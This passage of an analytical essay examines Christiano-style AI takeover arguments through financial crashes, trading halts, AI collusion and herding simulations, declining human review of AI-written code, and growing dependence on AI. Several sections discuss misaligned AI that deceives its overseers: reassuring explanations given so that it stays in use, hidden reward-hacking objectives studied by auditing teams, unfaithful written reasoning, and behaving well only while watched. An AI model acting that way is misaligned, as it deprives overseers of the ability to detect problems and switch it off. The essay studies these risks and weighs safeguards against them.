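US share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010, largely because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further losses. A futures contract fixes a price now for a deal that takes effect later. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The two US market regulators reconstructed what happened next in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

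High-frequency programs bought many of the first contracts. They normally hold a position only briefly, and at 2:41 they began to sell as well. Few other buyers were left, so the programs traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund company's program counted this trading as volume and sold faster. The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

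At 2:45:28, before anyone knew why the price was falling, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover.

For a few minutes, individual shares fared worse. Many firms had set their systems to pause if prices moved too sharply, which was sensible for each firm but removed buyers from the market when sellers most needed them. Some sell orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes, which firms had posted at extreme prices because they were required to quote a price. Shares in some large companies traded for a penny, and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

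The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation of the crash, and it didn't mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. In April 2015 US prosecutors charged him with using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, giving a false impression of how many people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty the next year. Researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but the investigators had missed someone who was trying to mislead the market, and an AI system with its own aims could be just as hard to find.

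The regulators had no single record of who placed which order. In 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, ordered the industry to build one. Brokers began reporting to the record in June 2020.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. In July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

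Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened on 1 August, but nobody acted on them. At 9:30, customer orders with the reused setting began to arrive. The missed server split each one into smaller orders and kept sending them, because Knight had earlier moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete. In a later order against the firm, the SEC found that 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

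During the faulty trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well. They needed about 45 minutes to stop the trading, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The trading did not trigger a market-wide halt because the program was buying some shares and selling others, so the market as a whole barely moved. The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks. Knight survived the week with $400 million from outside investors, and a rival took it over the following year.

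Knight worked out enough to stop the losses the same morning, but the SEC did not publish its findings until October 2013, more than 14 months later. People could also read every line of the code responsible, whereas nobody could read a neural network that way or fix one by removing a single faulty function.

### Why trading halts work

US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. Market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. A separate rule sets a band around each share's average price over the last five minutes. If trading stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes.

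These halts depend on some unusual features of finance. Prices are public and change every moment, so an exchange can detect trouble without understanding its cause. Trading can stop for a few minutes with little harm, because an investor can usually buy the same share 15 minutes later. The exchange can also cancel a trade, since US buyers and sellers don't settle until the next working day. Orders for US shares have to go through venues that obey the same rules, so a halt stops trading for everyone at once instead of leaving some firms to sell after others have left the market.

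The halt is ordinary automation, so it can't have hidden aims. It lets people control trading programs they don't understand, at least for 15 minutes. This supports the point that losing control of enforcement would matter more than losing understanding.

Trading halts can also make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it. One likely reason for the closures is that investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. If people can learn to act before a halt, AI agents that plan ahead could learn to do so too.

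Cryptocurrency markets, where Svanevik expects agents soonest, lack these protections and are among the hardest markets to stop. Their exchanges run day and night with no market-wide halt, and nobody can simply cancel a payment once a blockchain has recorded it. In about a day in October 2025, exchanges' programs closed more than $19 billion in bets that traders had made with borrowed money, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

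### Programs that learn to collude

A trading halt responds to sudden price movements, so it would miss programs that cooperated without causing them. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether trading programs would learn to cooperate without being instructed to.

Researchers simulated a market in which a few informed traders know more than everyone else about what an asset is worth. Each can profit by buying when the price is too low and selling when it is too high. But their trades push the price towards the true value, which shrinks the profit for all of them. They would earn more in total if they all traded less, but each would be tempted to trade more than its share.

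A learning program controlled each informed trader. It kept a running estimate of the profit from each possible order in each situation, tried orders at random at first, and then increasingly chose those with the highest estimates. The programs could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to consider one another. They still learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have in a competitive market.

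The programs got there in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, each program could infer fairly well from the price what its rivals had done. The programs held back as long as the price looked normal, but traded aggressively for a while if it suggested that a rival had not held back. This response works like a threat, although no program ever made one. When random trading was heavy, the programs could not have detected such a rival. Instead, an unlucky loss could lower a program's estimate of a bold order's value so far that it never tried that order again. When all the programs made this mistake, they all traded timidly and profited from it. Dou and his co-authors call this "artificial stupidity".

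Both routes left the market with less accurate prices. They would also be hard to prosecute, because laws against price-fixing generally require an agreement and the programs had none.

The programs were simple, though, and the market was a simulation with few informed traders. In a real market, a newcomer could profit by trading where the others held back. The best evidence from outside a simulation comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), in which Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so the evidence is only suggestive.

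Dou and Goldstein's newer work considers AI traders that can plan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. These investors are easy to exploit because a trader can push a price up, wait for them to buy and then sell to them. Unlike the cautiously trading programs in the earlier experiments, a trader using this strategy would accept a cost now for a later gain, which is closer to the strategic behaviour that worries Christiano.

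### Many agents selling at once

AI systems could also act together just because they follow similar rules. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for ordinary investors. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the client's risk and trades. The share prices come from 33 years of real returns on 20 large US companies, adjusted for the effect of the agents' trades. The agents follow set rules and are not language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models.

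The number of independent opinions in this market is surprisingly small. Suppose that *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from clients' own circumstances, and ρ is the share of the rest that all AI models have in common. *H* measures how concentrated the AI providers are, and is the sum of their squared market shares. As the number of clients grows, the agents' views become equivalent to those of this many independent investors:

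1 / [(1 − *h*) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × *H*)]

Kohli set *h* to 0.4, ρ to 0.48 and *H* to 0.66. The value of *H* reflects one provider's 80.5% share of chatbot use. With these values, even millions of clients are equivalent to only about two independent investors. If use were spread equally across a very large number of providers, *H* would approach zero, but the equivalent number of investors would rise only to about 3.5.

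In the simulation, the agents' uniform opinions mostly didn't cause crashes. An agent that prefers one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions concentrate money in the same companies without pulling it out of the market as a whole. Market-wide selling came from the risk controls, which cut many clients' holdings simultaneously when prices became unstable or losses passed a limit.

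Kohli found that agents managing 5% of the market caused falls of at least 1.41% over five days in the most severe 1% of cases. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as the worst falls caused by an older kind of automated adviser, which worked from the same opinions but reviewed each client only once a month. Kohli then simulated several remedies.

| Change | Effect on the worst five-day falls |
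|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | No measurable change |
| More personalised advice | 3% to 6% larger |
| Random noise added to each agent's views | Between no change and 12% larger |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| Different risk settings for different clients | 52% smaller |
| A cap on agents' trading once it passes a threshold | 27% to 59% smaller |
| Spread trades, varied settings and a cap together | 63% smaller |

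The strictest cap was in force on more than half of all days, which would be hard to accept in practice. When the cap was combined with the other two changes, it applied on only 0.7% of days, because those changes had already removed most of the sudden selling. Extra providers did help if a single provider spread bad information. The same error lowered the market by 1.05% when the provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers.

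Kohli's agents trade only shares, and no investor anticipates their trades and bets against them. There is not yet enough data on real agents' trades to check the results. Still, it is encouraging that the most useful remedies change simple settings and don't require anyone to understand the AI models. These remedies assume that the agents keep to those settings, which a misaligned agent would be less likely to do.

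### The Bank of England's changing view

In October 2025 Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, meaning no threat to the whole financial system, as the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall said herding, in which many traders make the same move together, was something to monitor. A parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

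By June 2026 the Bank was questioning one of the usual safeguards. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, argued that having a human in the loop for every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. She also raised the idea of a market-wide kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A kill switch is simplest to use before agents become the main buyers and sellers. After that, switching them off could leave few others trading, much as the firms' automatic pauses did in 2010.

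In November, Hall gave a stronger warning that AI trading agents could collude, make prices swing more widely and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. At its meeting on 19 November, the full committee said the risk is growing that agents will act against what their developers and users intend as they take on more complex tasks with little human involvement, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). The committee pointed to recent incidents involving both single agents and groups of them, and called for strict limits on what agents can access.

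According to Business Quarter, the committee considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be still limited, which is consistent with what Hall had said a year earlier about current risk. But the Bank was now concerned about agents pursuing the wrong aims as well as traders making the same move, and the newer concern is much closer to Christiano's argument. The committee also accepted that regulation could not prevent every disruption, and said the aim should be to contain failures and recover from them.

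### Factories and war

Competition for speed carries over easily from finance to other domains. An army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't, just as Hall lost the race to trade on the jobs figures. Failures would probably take time to explain there too, and could take longer than in finance, because a factory or an army has nothing like the exchanges' second-by-second record of prices.

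Factories share some of the features that make trading halts work. A manager can stop a production line and scrap a bad batch, but stopping a steelworks or a chip plant at the wrong moment can ruin whatever is inside. Faults can also take longer to notice than a badly wrong price, which stands out within seconds. A weak batch of medicine may go undetected until patients fail to recover. Factories have no central exchange that could halt them all at once, but this also means they don't all pass their mistakes to one another within seconds.

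War has almost none of these features. Each side hides what it is doing, and a commander who pauses alone gives the enemy an advantage. No institution like an exchange has the power to stop both armies, and nobody can cancel a missile strike the next day. The record from finance is therefore most reassuring about domains where an outside party can halt all competitors at once, and is little reason for reassurance about armies that rely on AI to fight at machine speed.

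## Why people stop understanding the systems they rely on

People wrote the program that ruined Knight Capital, and investigators could read every line of it afterwards. The second premise of the takeover argument is that people will lose this ability to understand the systems they rely on as AI systems take over essential domains. Christiano gave several causes. Some leave people too little time to understand what AI systems do, and others would prevent them from understanding it even with unlimited time.

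### Where the understanding goes

An AI system can learn from far more records than a person could read. Amazon trained one of its DeepFleet networks on up to about five million robot-hours of movement. A person watching one robot day and night would need about 570 years to see that much. Such a network might predict a traffic jam among the robots from a pattern that shows up only across thousands of shifts. A warehouse manager could check the prediction by looking at the floor a minute later, but nothing in the manager's experience would explain it.

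AI systems also work too fast for anyone to follow. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the engineer who created a widely used program called Bun, had copies of Claude rewrite it in another programming language. At their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need more than three hours to read one minute's output. A company can wait for its reviewers because the code doesn't change while they read it, but an army under attack doesn't have time to wait for people to review what its AI systems are doing.

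AI systems are also harder to understand when many of them work together, because they affect one another. Early in the Bun project, many copies of Claude worked in one shared folder. About two minutes in, one copy set unfinished work aside, another brought it back, and then a further command discarded unsaved changes. These commands are routine for a programmer working alone, so a person who knew how one copy behaved could still have failed to foresee the problem. Sumner noticed it and banned the commands. He later ran about 64 copies at a time.

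Unlike things that people use directly, parts made for other machines don't have to make sense to people. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University reported using deep learning to design components for wireless chips. The layouts look almost random. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, although engineers can measure how well they perform. The same can be true of documents that AI systems write for each other. Before the Bun rewrite began, Claude compiled a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, for other copies of Claude to consult. Sumner read the table, but the copies would have used it even if he hadn't.

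Automating deployment is a less obvious cause. At present, whoever fits AI to a domain has to learn about it. An engineer who wants to predict pump failures has to find out which sensors are unreliable and what the maintenance crew already listens for. If an AI system does this work, the company still gets its predictions, but nobody has had to learn about the pumps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and has described a stage of adoption at which Claude starts most of the agents and people "monitor by exception". Cherny said Anthropic was one stage short of this and pushing towards it.

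Bodkin and his co-authors expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that is too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who uses a pseudonym, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. If volume is the main problem, people could recover much of the understanding they have lost by slowing down or hiring more reviewers, though neither would help with a chip layout that no engineer can follow.

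### Four kinds of understanding

Suppose a learned controller in a data centre turns down a pump on a hot afternoon. An operator might know why the controller did this, how the controller and the cooling plant work as a whole, whether the new setting is right, or how to fix things if the servers overheat. A good human engineer usually has all four kinds of understanding, so it is easy to assume that someone who has one kind also has the others.

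The abilities to detect, explain and repair a system's failure often don't go together. Google's operators could run their data center cooling without the neural network, so they could repair a failure without knowing why the network had produced a particular setting. Knight Capital's staff had all the code and could see that the trades were wrong, but their first repair made the losses worse. A lawyer can confirm that ChatGPT invented a court case without knowing why it did.

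Each kind of understanding also protects people in a different way. Someone who can tell whether an output is right will notice when a system goes wrong, and someone who can repair the system may then be able to act. Knowing how the whole system works helps people predict what it will do in conditions where it has no track record, such as a war or a blackout.

### Proofs that people can trust before they grasp them

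Mathematics is the clearest example of this separation. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician or an AI system states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The kernel is ordinary automation, and it is short enough for experts to inspect.

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One was that year's hardest problem, which only five of about 600 contestants solved. AI systems have since moved on to famous open problems. When Lean verifies a proof that solves one, mathematicians know the theorem is true before any of them has worked out why.

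This trust does not depend on the aims of whoever wrote the proof, which is true of few other safeguards. The kernel would reject a false step even if a misaligned AI system wrote the proof.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because Lean checks exactly what the writer typed. Lean's standard mathematical library, for example, has the surprising convention that 1 divided by 0 equals 0, so a carelessly worded statement may be true only because of that convention. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

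Lean provides only one of the four kinds of understanding. Mathematicians may not see why a proof takes a particular approach. If they want to prove a slightly stronger theorem, Lean can show them which step fails but not how to fix it. This does little harm in mathematics, because a theorem stays true however long they take to study it.

### Which essential domains have a proof checker

Lean works because mathematicians can state precisely what counts as correct, and because checking a proof requires no outside facts. Some parts of computing nearly meet these conditions. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems that are good at writing proofs could make such proofs take much less work. Chipmakers use similar methods on parts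 of their processors, partly because a division error in Intel's Pentium chip cost the company $475 million in 1994.

A weaker kind of check is more common. Sumner moved Bun to Rust, a language whose compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) rejects most code that would use memory after giving it up. That rules out one large class of mistakes in about 96% of Bun's Rust code, but the compiler doesn't check whether the program does what its users want. In the other 4%, programmers have switched off some of these protections, often to connect to older software.

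Most essential domains have useful checks, but they cover only the part of the work that someone can specify exactly.

| Domain | What people can check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Whether code passes its tests or, for small programs, meets a specification | Whether the tests or the specification ask for the right thing |
| Manufacturing | Whether a part matches its drawing | Whether the design is safe over many years |
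| Logistics | Whether goods arrive and a route meets its deadlines | Whether the network would survive a disruption |
| Finance | Whether accounts balance and trades stay within limits | Whether an investment is sound |
| Law | Whether a cited case exists | Whether the argument is a good one |
| Defence | Whether a missile hit its coordinates | Whether the coordinates were a legitimate target |

### What happened when programmers doubled their output

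People have handed over more work to AI in software than in any other domain, and software offers the best evidence so far. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. By April 2026, the average had risen from about 21 pull requests per active developer each month to 44, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

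The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

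Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But a faulty change is reversed only after someone notices the fault, and He and colleagues warn that their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

Nobody tested what these developers understood. But programmers learn a codebase partly by reviewing each other's changes. If AI reviewers catch mistakes as well as people did, the code can stay just as good while fewer and fewer people know how it works. The company's figures are consistent with this, but also with developers having skipped only reviews that would have taught them nothing.

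*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, most pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, even though people who know a program less well would normally need more checking.

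Human reviewers are also turning to AI to understand the code they review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. The number of human reviews therefore overstates how much of the code people have understood without AI's help.

### Two programs that AI rewrote

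Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code depends on it. Bun's main code was about 535,000 lines long, and Sumner thought three engineers who knew it well would need a year to rewrite it by hand. The copies of Claude rewrote it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices.

One copy translated each piece of code, and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewing copies saw only the change and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. Sumner watched the output and read a lot of the code, comparing old and new side by side. When something went wrong, he changed the process that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. The final test was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks on each major operating system. The new code took 11 days to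 write. The team adopted it on 14 May but released it only in August, about three months later, according to *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026).

Sumner argues that his team still understands Bun, because the new code is a mechanical translation that anyone who understands the original can follow. The rewrite's 19 known mistakes, since fixed, weaken his argument slightly, because most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a safety check. The old language runs such checks in every version of a program, but the new one removes them from the version that users get, so the step disappeared too. A programmer who read the new code with the old language in mind would have seen nothing wrong. Still, 19 mistakes in about a million new lines is very few, and the new version also fixed 128 older bugs.

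The agents kept producing work after the rewrite. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026), Tom Lockwood, a developer who doubts the larger claims about the project, counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Some may have been duplicates or abandoned attempts, but someone had to check them to find out which.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, used AI agents to rewrite the software that runs its Copilot agent. The rewrite took about fourteen and a half weeks and produced more than 800,000 lines. Stephen Toub, the engineer who led the work, said in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". According to Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026), the agents cost about $120,000, and Toub's teammates built connecting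 software and reviewed the work, but no human read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work went through 128 pull requests. These averaged more than 6,000 lines each, while the median AI-written change at the company that He and colleagues studied had 66.

The new code in both projects was easier to understand than AI-written systems will usually be, because the engineers already knew the old program and could compare the new one with it. They would have neither advantage with a system that AI designed from scratch. The rewrites are good evidence that people can rely on code nobody has fully read, if they have thorough tests. They don't show whether the same teams could find and fix a serious fault without AI, because the teams were never required to try.

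### Can people explain and repair what AI wrote?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI scored an average of 50% and the group without it 67%, with the widest gap on questions about debugging. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the tasks. Developers who repeatedly had the assistant debug their code did worst, scoring about 24%, and those who left all the coding to it scored about 39%. Those who asked it to explain things did much better, but the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with.

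In *Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2026), developers added features to a program, some with an AI assistant, and different developers then had to extend that code without AI. The second group did about as well whether or not AI had helped write the code.

The two findings are compatible, because a person who delegates work may learn less about it while a competent stranger can still take it over. But the strangers in that experiment had learned to program without relying heavily on AI, and the program they had to read was small. Both experiments also used assistants much weaker than the agents that rewrote Bun.

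Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to test whether an AI company's staff understand their own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of AI research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. If they failed, any release that depended on the work would have to wait. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, auditing 17 projects at random would give a 99% chance of catching at least one, since 1 − 0.75<sup>17</sup> is about 0.99. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes AI companies show this kind of understanding before they continue development.

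### The objection that nobody understands the economy now

Christiano's Amazon warehouse example shows how little most people understand of what they rely on, but the objection is stronger if it starts from things that no single person understands. In his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*, the economist Leonard Read argued that nobody knows how to make a pencil, because the knowledge is spread among loggers, graphite miners, factory workers and many others. General anaesthetics are a stronger example, because doctors have used them since the 1840s and scientists still don't fully agree on how they work. If people can safely trust a drug that nobody fully understands, perhaps they can safely trust an AI system too.

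Christiano agreed with much of this and did not think it inherently bad if only AI systems understand some things. His scenario differs in that "there is no human who knows what's going on really", or at least in that most of those who know the details aren't human.

The pencil differs from Christiano's scenario because knowledge of pencils is spread among people, so anyone who wants to know why the leads keep breaking can eventually find a person who can explain it. Regulators investigated the flash crash in this way, using records and interviews to work out most of what had happened. In Christiano's scenario, the same kind of investigation would lead to an AI system rather than a person.

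No expert fully understands how anaesthetics work. Doctors rely instead on a very long record of results, and on the fact that a drug has no aims and acts the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Developers replace AI models every few months, so no model builds up a record like that, and a misaligned system could behave well for as long as people were watching. Where there is good reason to rule that out, people can reasonably accept not understanding an AI system, much as they accept not understanding an anaesthetic.

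### Asking AI to explain

The more hopeful objection is that AI may give people more understanding than it takes away. A model can explain a contract or a power station to anyone who asks, at any level and as many times as they like, which no human expert would have the patience to do.

Such explanations are most valuable when they direct people to something they can check. During the Bun rewrite, one copy of Claude reviewing the code spotted that the program would free a piece of memory while another part was still using it, and then free it again. It named the line and described the sequence of events, so a programmer could confirm the fault without trusting Claude. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* uses AI comments this way, looking at the code a comment points to and then drawing an independent conclusion.

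Many explanations can't be checked like that, particularly a model's account of its own decisions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. There was no sign of deceit. The model had learned both to add and to describe addition, but nothing in its training had connected the two.

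A model's written reasoning can also leave out what led to its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a user who sees only the reasoning can't tell whether it left something out.

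A misaligned system would also have a motive to mislead people. Suppose, for illustration, that people think there is a 10% chance that a system is misaligned, and they ask it to explain a suspicious decision. An aligned system would give a reassuring explanation 95% of the time, and a misaligned one trying to stay in use would do so 90% of the time. A reassuring explanation should then lower their estimate only from 10% to about 9.5%. The explanation may be clear, detailed and even true, but it is weak evidence of alignment because they would probably have heard something similar whether or not the system was misaligned.

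Interpretability researchers try to get around this by studying what happens inside a model. The work on addition is an example, and the method was still laborious in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human effort. By October 2026 the field had not advanced far enough for Bodkin and colleagues to include it in their audits. They would not ask engineers to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands, which they consider limited.

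Interpretability may be more useful for answering narrow questions about a model's aims. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers score answers, and to keep quiet about it. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. The three teams that found it had access to the model's internals and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. But the researchers had planted this objective themselves, and one that arose by accident in a much larger model could be harder to find.

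## How dependence grows and becomes hard to reverse

A company that can no longer follow what its AI systems are doing could, in principle, stop using them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains why it might not.

In one account, dependence grows through an "erosion of control" that begins with competition. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind companies that allow it. As AI speeds up the work, everyone needs more of it to keep up. People then lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and stopping the systems would cut off the livelihoods that depend on them. Governments face the same pressure, because an army that gave up its AI would be weaker than an enemy that kept it. In this account, humans can lose control without anyone deciding to surrender it or any AI system seizing it, because each step saves time or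 money and looks sensible at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer reasoning rather than measurements, and they don't estimate how long the process would take. But simple arithmetic can test their argument about competition, and researchers have studied the loss of skill directly.

### Why two rivals would both delegate

Suppose two delivery companies each make a profit of $10 million a year while people plan their routes. Either company could hand the planning to AI systems, which do it faster and more cheaply. If only one does, it cuts its prices and wins customers, so its profit rises to $16 million and its rival's falls to $4 million. If both do, they cut prices equally, neither wins customers, and each makes $10 million again.

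A company that delegates also lays off its planners, so it can't do their work by hand if the AI fails. Suppose both companies correctly estimate that such failures cost an average of $2 million a year. One company's profit after that cost depends on both companies' choices as follows.

| | Rival keeps its planners | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its planners | $10 million | $4 million |
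| Company delegates | $14 million | $8 million |

The company earns $4 million more by delegating, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both delegate and earn $8 million each, although each would have earned $10 million if neither had delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Warning the companies about the risk would not help, since they have already taken it into account. Each earns more by delegating until the expected cost of failure reaches $6 million a year, even though any cost above zero leaves both worse off than if neither had delegated.

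The $2 million covers only the companies' own losses. If a failure leaves a hospital without medicine, patients bear much of the harm, and the company has little financial reason to count it. In years when nothing goes badly wrong, customers get cheaper deliveries, so a regulator may see no reason to interfere.

A rule that made both companies keep enough planners would solve the problem, because neither could then undercut the other by dismissing them. A government can impose such a rule on two companies in the same country, but nobody can easily impose one on two hostile armies, so the argument is strongest in that case. It is weakest where AI is still worse than people at the job, since Amazon, for example, gains nothing by giving robot arms the items they can't pick up.

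Dependence can grow even without competition. Google's data centre operators stopped approving each change to the cooling mainly because doing it by hand took too much effort.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the risk from dependence is hard to stop at its source. A developer can try to remove a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but dependence comes from the model being good at ordinary work, which is what customers pay for. Most of the precautions therefore have to come later, when companies are already using the system.

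### How the cost of switching off rises

Delegating planning to AI is hard to undo once the human planners are gone, and much of the saving comes from no longer paying them. Young people also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Years later, hospitals were still struggling to recruit radiologists. If students had taken his advice, the shortage would have been much worse and slow to fix, because training a radiologist takes about a decade.

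Suppose the delivery company starts with just enough people to plan all its routes by hand. Each year, a fifth of those who can still do it leave or lose the skill, while the AI systems allow deliveries to grow by 15%.

| Years after delegating | People able to plan by hand (start = 100) | Deliveries (start = 100) | Share of deliveries people could handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
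| 1 | 80 | 115 | 70% |
| 3 | 51 | 152 | 34% |
| 5 | 33 | 201 | 16% |

If the company switched the AI off after five years, it would miss more deliveries than it handled in total at the start. This is partly due to lost skill and partly due to growth, since even if every planner had stayed and kept in practice, they could have handled only half of the deliveries. These rates are invented, and a real company might lose its fallback more slowly or keep some planners on purpose. Still, the company in this example lost its fallback without ever having to decide to give it up, just by leaving vacancies unfilled and accepting new customers.

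As switching off an AI system becomes more expensive, people will also want stronger evidence of misalignment before they do it. Suppose a misaligned system would do $100 million of harm if left running, and switching it off in time would prevent all of it. If switching it off costs $1 million, doing so is worthwhile whenever the chance of misalignment is above 1%, but if it costs $30 million, the chance has to be above 30%. Evidence about an AI system's aims is often weak, so a warning that would have justified switching it off in the first year of deployment might not justify it in the fifth. Dependence can therefore keep a misaligned system running even if the system does nothing to avoid being switched off.

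### Do people lose the skills they stop using?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this worry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automated whatever they could and left people to watch the machine and take over if it failed. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention slips after about half an hour. When they do have to take over, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal, but lack of practice has left them with less.

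Bainbridge noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, an experience the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get the least practice.

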